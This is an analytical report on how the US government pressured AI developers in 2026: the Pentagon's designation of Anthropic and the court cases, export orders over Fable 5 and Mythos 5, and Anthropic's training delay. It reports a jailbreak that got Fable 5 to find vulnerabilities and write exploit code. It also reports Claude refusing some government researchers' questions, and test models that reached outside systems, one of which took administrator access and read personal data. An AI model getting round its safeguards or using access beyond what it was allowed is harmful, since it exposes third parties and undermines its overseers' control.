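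Anthropic replied that it agreed the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Anthropic described its limits as judgements about its own product. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else if it disagreed.

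The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic's business with other customers. The argument would be stronger if every capable developer insisted on the same limits, because a few executives could then decide what an elected government's military may do. But Hegseth had said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

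The claim that the banned uses were already illegal also weakens the Pentagon's case, because if it was true, the limits would have restricted the military very little. The Pentagon could answer that it objected to Anthropic deciding what the limits covered, since a company might consider something mass surveillance even if a court would allow it.

Michael made the disagreement sound wider in November. In a CNBC interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin's account mentions only the two bans as the reasons the negotiations failed. Michael may have been referring to the stricter terms for commercial customers, which could affect defence contractors.

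### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin, in California, heard the challenge to the social media posts and to the designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

Lin's August ruling gave four main reasons for setting the government's actions aside:

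- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo justifying the designation said that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Anthropic had received no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them, as the Fifth Amendment requires.
- Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur.
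- The official reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

The government had argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin rejected this argument, drawing on *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on officials' threats. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

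The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the risk of interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

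Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The judges relied on government evidence that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. They reasoned that a model refusing to cooperate during a battle could get people killed, and that under FASCSA it did not matter whether its developer meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

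| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of the procedural failures | Serious enough to help invalidate the designation | Harmless |
| Result | The government may not enforce the designation or the posts | The designation stands |

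Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. The judges still disagree about why the Pentagon acted, though both motives may have played a part. The majority's explanation fits the timing, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after he refused its terms. But Michael's memo is direct evidence for Lin's explanation, since it lists the company's public statements as a reason for distrust.

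The majority's use of the evidence has also drawn criticism. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited. Lin had found that the agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version.

The appeals court's reading makes future threats more credible. If a developer's limits on use can alone count as a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can threaten any developer that has such limits, even if it doesn't suspect sabotage. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

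The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December 2026.

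Until the full court rules otherwise, the FASCSA designation remains in force and Lin's injunction blocks the other designation. Contractors may have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, but Mondaq advises that they have no duty to do so until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Some parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. According to April news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the company's Mythos model.

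## The US government's requests to limit model releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it available to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency was reportedly deploying the model that month. The Pentagon had pressed Anthropic in February to loosen its limits, but from late April other parts of the government pressed Anthropic, and later OpenAI, to release models more slowly.

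### From one withheld model to an executive order

Anthropic gave a group of companies and institutions access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic said its eventual goal was safe deployment "at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. Willison was not given access, but he thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

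Anthropic presented its decision to withhold Mythos as its own judgement of the risk, so that decision isn't a case of informal pressure. The pressure began when the company wanted to widen access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, and cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was already discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

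The objection does not seem to have limited access for long. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June. It is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection or Anthropic went ahead despite it.

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. CAISI tests models before and after release, partly in classified settings, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards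 reduced or removed, so testers can see what an attacker who bypassed the safeguards could do.

CAISI's agreements let officials examine a model but not block its release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials were not blocking releases at that stage. But the White House was already considering a formal review of new models. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that people at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The threat of regulation had also helped bring about the White House pledge of 2023.

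Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to "other trusted partners", whom they could choose together with officials. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public might wait considerably longer.

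Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much government machinery it creates for reviewing models before release. One clause prevents officials from using the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, but another preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such an authority ten days later.

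### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind.

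At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

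The government did not publish the order or name its legal basis, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but it had never applied one to every non-American worldwide.

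The letter that ended the restrictions supports this reading. According to the wording reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for a "deemed export", which in export law means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

The order was formal because it bound Anthropic, but it lacked several protections that formal rules usually offer. Anthropic had no published standard from which to work out how to comply. The 2018 act also exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review of agency action, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic complied the same evening and said it would work to restore access.

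Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, had found the jailbreak. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But others can easily repeat the comparison, and the company named OpenAI's and Moonshot's models as well as its own.

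The two sides negotiated for two weeks. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while Amodei stayed mostly in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests were right, this change improved safety only slightly, because the technique revealed no capabilities that other models lacked.

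Anthropic's promises about later models may matter more. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. Anthropic also publicly offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and compute for their research. The order concerned two existing models, but it led Anthropic to make commitments about future models as well, which the government could back up with a new order.

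### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during these negotiations. On 24 June, Altman told employees that the model would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, The Information reported the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A person familiar with the matter said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

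No one has identified a law that required OpenAI to agree. The executive order could not have required it, because the framework it created was voluntary and agencies had not yet designed it.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe an arrangement between these two accounts, in which OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. If OpenAI would not admit a customer without favourable feedback, the feedback worked much like approval.

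OpenAI complied but said in its statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Altman had told staff that he had made the same point to the government. OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and The Information reports that Altman told employees much the same at the meeting on 24 June. In his memo the next day, he wrote that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

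The request clearly changed the launch. Altman wrote on X that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for going slowly. It cited the model's large step up in ability as a reason for a phased release, and it planned to keep testing the safeguards with outside experts during the preview. But it had also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy.

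GPT-5.6 became publicly available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Officials described their role differently for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Lutnick had said that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman called the process "very productive" in a television interview. He had been less positive in June, but by the time of the interview GPT-5.6 had launched and he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next release.

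| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Reason | National security, apparently a reported jailbreak | Abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Legal basis | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | None identified |
| Immediate effect | Both models offline for everyone | Access for around 20 companies |
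| Conditions | Commitments on security, reporting and future models | Names of early customers go to the government; continued testing |
| Length | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days |
| Consequence of refusing | Breach of a binding order | Unstated |

### Whether the order made the request effective

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed it. In the compliance condition, the order would have raised *p*, the chance of retaliation. It also showed OpenAI roughly how large the loss, *L*, would be, because what happened to Anthropic was public.

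Suppose, with invented numbers, that limiting access for two weeks would cost OpenAI $200 million and an export order would cost it $600 million. Ignoring any favours at stake, OpenAI should comply with a request to limit access if the chance of an order is above one in three. If it put that chance at 10 per cent before 12 June and at 40 per cent after seeing the order against Anthropic, that order would have changed its decision from launching to waiting. But if the limited preview cost only $50 million, OpenAI would have complied even at 10 per cent, and the order against Anthropic would have made no difference.

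There is some evidence that OpenAI would have cooperated anyway. According to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, and that Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI had therefore accepted considerable government involvement before it saw any order. It also knew it might have to stagger the release.

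OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 customers. Its expectations may have been wrong, or the government's demands may have grown during June. If they grew, the most obvious reason is the dispute over Fable 5. Officials had just learned of a jailbreak in one model with strong hacking abilities and were about to see another such model. In that case, the Anthropic dispute influenced both the officials' requests and OpenAI's response.

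OpenAI's explanation suggests that it expected trouble if it refused. If it had felt free to ignore the request, it could have released the model broadly that Friday. A limited preview was a faster route to broad availability only if refusing might have led to a longer delay. OpenAI did not say what consequences it feared. It could have received an order like the one Anthropic received, or officials could have been slower to help with later releases or less willing to buy its products.

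The order probably made OpenAI more willing to accept the strict version of the request, but this is an inference, because no document or participant's statement links OpenAI's decision to Anthropic's experience. OpenAI had also cooperated earlier, so the order is unlikely to have been the only cause.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Many of the critics did not object to government review itself. Anthropic's statement on the June order supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, who leads a political action committee that supports AI safety, told CNN that a government may recall dangerous AI models but called the existing approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Gold's CNN article, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, also reported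 that companies were confused about which agency was in charge. The Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic, while the White House had made the request to OpenAI.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The criticism seems right about Fable 5. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The government must have had a stricter test in mind, or it would have recalled other companies' models too, but it never published one. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale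 would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

#### Favouritism

Unpublished criteria also make it hard to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples in which the president holds back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family has invested, or gives one political party early access before an election. The suspicion that officials singled out Anthropic has more basis, because the Pentagon had been fighting the company since February. Just Security noted soon after the order that nobody had explained why it covered only Anthropic's models.

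The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit its launch. But officials sent OpenAI a request and let it negotiate before its launch, while they sent Anthropic a binding letter on a Friday evening. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Fable 5 was already in public use and officials may have thought they had to act fast. They could still have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model first, but Anthropic's published account mentions no such request.

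Early access may also have been unfair, because a company among the first 20 customers could use GPT-5.6 for almost two weeks before its competitors. That is a small advantage for most businesses, though it may be larger for a security firm that sells its ability to find software flaws.

#### Lost ground to China

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that the administration was departing "at our peril" from its strategy of winning a race with China through innovation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes him along with the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. He argued that AI companies are worth less if the government can delay their best products. Investors and officials were therefore putting opposing pressures on AI companies, and Anthropic faced both because it had confidentially filed for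 its stock market listing only weeks before the order.

The delays were short compared with the American lead. DeepSeek had estimated in April that its V4 model's reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the best models, so a wait of two or three weeks would use up only part of the gap. If the government held back every American model for 30 days, each would arrive 30 days late, but the delays would not add up unless developers waited to release one model before training the next. A long or unpredictable review could do more harm, because customers might settle on a Chinese model in the meantime.

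The China argument is stronger when it concerns security. Axios cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If that is true, attackers could use a Chinese model, and holding back an American one would mainly inconvenience defenders. But a few days later Axios described China as only "moving closer" to a competitor for Mythos, so Chinese developers may have matched the models then on public sale but not the ones that worried officials. In that case the restrictions had some value while the gap lasted.

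#### The case for acting informally

The administration's defenders can argue first that it acted quickly. Anthropic's model had been public for three days when the Commerce Department acted, and the White House limited GPT-5.6 before anyone outside a small group could misuse it. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety. Just Security criticised the secrecy of the Anthropic order but acknowledged that private, one-off directives may have been the department's only tool unless the government was willing to regulate more broadly. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that the administration's effort to set rules was now "the right thing" for companies and government, but that the country should never have reached this point without a legal foundation.

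Secrecy also has legitimate uses. Publishing the details of a working jailbreak would have helped people copy it, and a developer that knew the questions in the executive order's classified tests could train its model to do well on them without making it safer. Neither reason explains why the government withheld the legal basis of the order against Anthropic or the general standard that Fable 5 had to meet.

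The extra time helped safety somewhat, though nobody has measured the benefit. OpenAI had two more weeks for experts to attack its safeguards while only a few customers had the model. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures could also help with later models, whereas the classifier Anthropic built to satisfy officials dealt mainly with one known technique.

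### The unpublished framework

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but did not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. A developer that had read the framework would know what officials expected, but competitors, customers and the public could not tell whether officials were applying it evenly.

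The think tank also accuses the administration of "pressuring others to join" its programme, without naming a company or describing a threat. Meta is the most likely target. By May CAISI had announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Meta was the largest American developer not on that list. Officials would have had a particular reason to want early access to Meta's models. Meta has published the weights of many of them, and no export order can bring back copies people have already downloaded, so the government's only useful chance to object is before release. Still, no request to Meta or change in its plans is known, so the case fails the first and third of the four questions, and pressure on Meta remains much less certain than pressure on OpenAI.

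The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September added outside auditors but, as reported, did not commit the companies to holding back a model. It therefore did not settle what a developer should do when officials ask it to delay a release.

### Keeping new models from British testers

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI, Britain's testing body, until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

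The senior official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in government software is dangerous to share before those flaws are fixed, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But UK AISI belongs to a close ally and has experience handling unreleased models, so the added risk was probably small.

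The official also said that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the launch of Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic's statement lists UK AISI among the organisations that tested the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. The claim could still be true if American testers went first and British testers followed before the launch. Otherwise, the policy must have been newer than the official suggested.

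Anthropic appears to have agreed to the request. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of US organisations, not to UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that his institute lacked access. Anthropic would not comment on the request, so its agreement is inferred from its actions. Its June commitments are a likely reason. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose export controls if the company did not cooperate on future models, and UK AISI's staff are mostly foreign nationals, whom his order had excluded. OpenAI also declined to comment, and it is unclear what it did.

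This request could reduce safety even though it slows the spread of a powerful model. UK AISI has no right to see a model at a particular time. If American officials use most of the weeks between the end of training and the launch, UK AISI may get the model too late for the developer to fix the problems it finds. The developer could postpone the launch to give UK AISI time, but it would then have to wait for two reviews in succession.

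The loss would be smaller if American testers could do the same work. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in July, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks in Trump's AI plan. The National Security Agency has far more money and hacking expertise, but the executive order assigned it a classified test of models' cyber abilities. UK AISI could publish its findings and look for other dangers, such as models that deceive their developers.

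## Public shareholders and Anthropic's delayed training run

In the summer of 2026, US officials pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to limit who could use models they had already trained. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. No published account mentions an outsider asking for this delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq 11 days earlier, so public shareholders would bear part of the cost of such a decision for the first time.

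### What public shareholders can do

A shareholder who dislikes a company's decision can sell their shares. A single sale hardly matters, but heavy selling lowers the price, and the company then has to issue more shares to raise the same sum. For example, a company that wants $10 billion needs to issue 100 million shares at $100 each but 125 million at $80. Staff paid partly in shares also become poorer, which makes it easier for rivals to hire them.

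A fund manager who threatens to sell unless a model launches sooner is applying informal pressure in the sense used here. A falling share price is not informal pressure, because most sellers make no demands and have only decided that the shares are worth less. Executives may also act on a guess about what would please the market, which is as hard to trace as the caution of the radio stations that dropped more songs than the FCC had listed.

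Shareholders can also vote, mainly on directors and major transactions, and can put proposals on the annual meeting's agenda. In the United States these proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority supports it. Shareholders have filed proposals about AI at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, for example to request a report on AI-generated misinformation.

The results of these votes are hard to compare, because the founders of Meta and Alphabet own special shares that give them a majority of the votes, while Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share. If founders with a fraction *f* of the votes oppose a proposal, and a fraction *s* of the other votes support it, the recorded support is

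(1 − *f*) × *s*

Suppose the founders hold 55 per cent of the votes and oppose the proposal, while 60 per cent of the other votes favour it. The company would report support of 27 per cent, which looks like a heavy defeat even though most of the outside votes were in favour.

A board that can safely ignore its shareholders may miss a useful warning. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta had spent years resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings.

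Shareholders do not always want a developer to go faster. Alphabet's shares fell in July 2026 after the company raised its investment plans. Investors who object to spending on data centres can slow the growth of training runs even if they do not care about safety. Anthropic faced similar doubts before it listed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, and cites slowing growth, falling prices for AI services and fixed bills for compute.

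### The February policy and the September essay

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional form of that commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, describes its replacement as a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic also recast some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that would keep risk low if every developer adopted them.

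Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February, the same month its revised policy dropped the commitment. Nobody has produced an investor's request or a document that links the two events, so the timing is the only basis for suspecting that investors influenced the policy. Competition could explain the change just as well, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors.

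On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up.

The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. That step lets outsiders watch a company but does not slow it down, and Anthropic could not carry out the other two alone.

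### What Anthropic told investors in October

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The risk factors section, where a company must warn investors about what could go wrong, ran to about 94 pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights.

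Anthropic also warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Investors had reason to take this seriously, because more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead if it delayed the finished model equally.

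Anthropic warned in its prospectus, in a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept no such limits. After reading the filing, thezvi concluded that pacing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own". On that reading, Anthropic would accept the evaluators but wait for the whole industry before doing anything else.

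The quoted sentence leaves open the possibility of Anthropic acting alone. In it, the company warns shareholders that it may accept limits its competitors do not have, and what that could cost them. Anthropic had already acted alone in the delay disclosed in the same document, which no rival had agreed to match. The newsletter is more convincing on Anthropic's general attitude, since the company seems to have promised investors no further slowdown of its own.

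Another part of the prospectus is in tension with the September essay. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning its models would increasingly build their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who bought shares because of that plan might reasonably object to limits on how Anthropic uses its models in research.

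### The delay and the 14-day rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but believed developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He announced several steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes these steps in detail.

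Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January 2027 instead of November 2026. It would use the time to better secure its model weights and improve its methods for making models behave as intended, and would wait longer if the work was unfinished in January. Small-scale internal research continued. Over the previous months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 further moves were under way.

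Anthropic also began testing a 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait gives researchers time to study the model before it is used to help build its successor. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days.

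The October and November announcements probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the protection of weights, and the stated lengths, more than a month and six weeks, are consistent. In November Anthropic added the dates, a second reason (the models' behaviour) and the possibility of an extension. Some news reports added to the confusion. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, for instance, opens by describing a postponed release, although the company had postponed only the start of training and any effect on its products would come months later.

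Amodei said that no particular security incident or concern had prompted the decision, though the prospectus disclosed incidents that might have. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, four models reached outside computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner had mistakenly left their internet access on. One of them gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data. These failures involved how the tests were run, not the theft of weights, so Amodei's statement may well be accurate.

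Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though six weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions another reason to consider the delay substantial. The evaluator METR, which Anthropic had let examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much improvement as 12 weeks did the previous year.

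That calculation somewhat overstates the delay's benefit, because research continued while the training run was on hold. Critics who want a much longer slowdown were polite but unimpressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay "a step in the right direction" but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there. If he is right about the time required, a delay of a few weeks at one company contributes very little, except perhaps as an example to others.

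### Why one day's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to the Associated Press. One day's rise is not enough to establish that investors reward caution, though a developer that believed they did would feel less pressure to hurry.

Investors already knew most of the news. Five weeks earlier, before its shares began trading, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the share price should already have reflected it. Only the extra detail and the new waiting period could have surprised them.

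The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, partly for security, and that Claude had made this much faster. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, and Mynavi News linked the fall to that passage. An investor who took the passage as proof that Claude could replace expensive business software had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares that was unrelated to safety.

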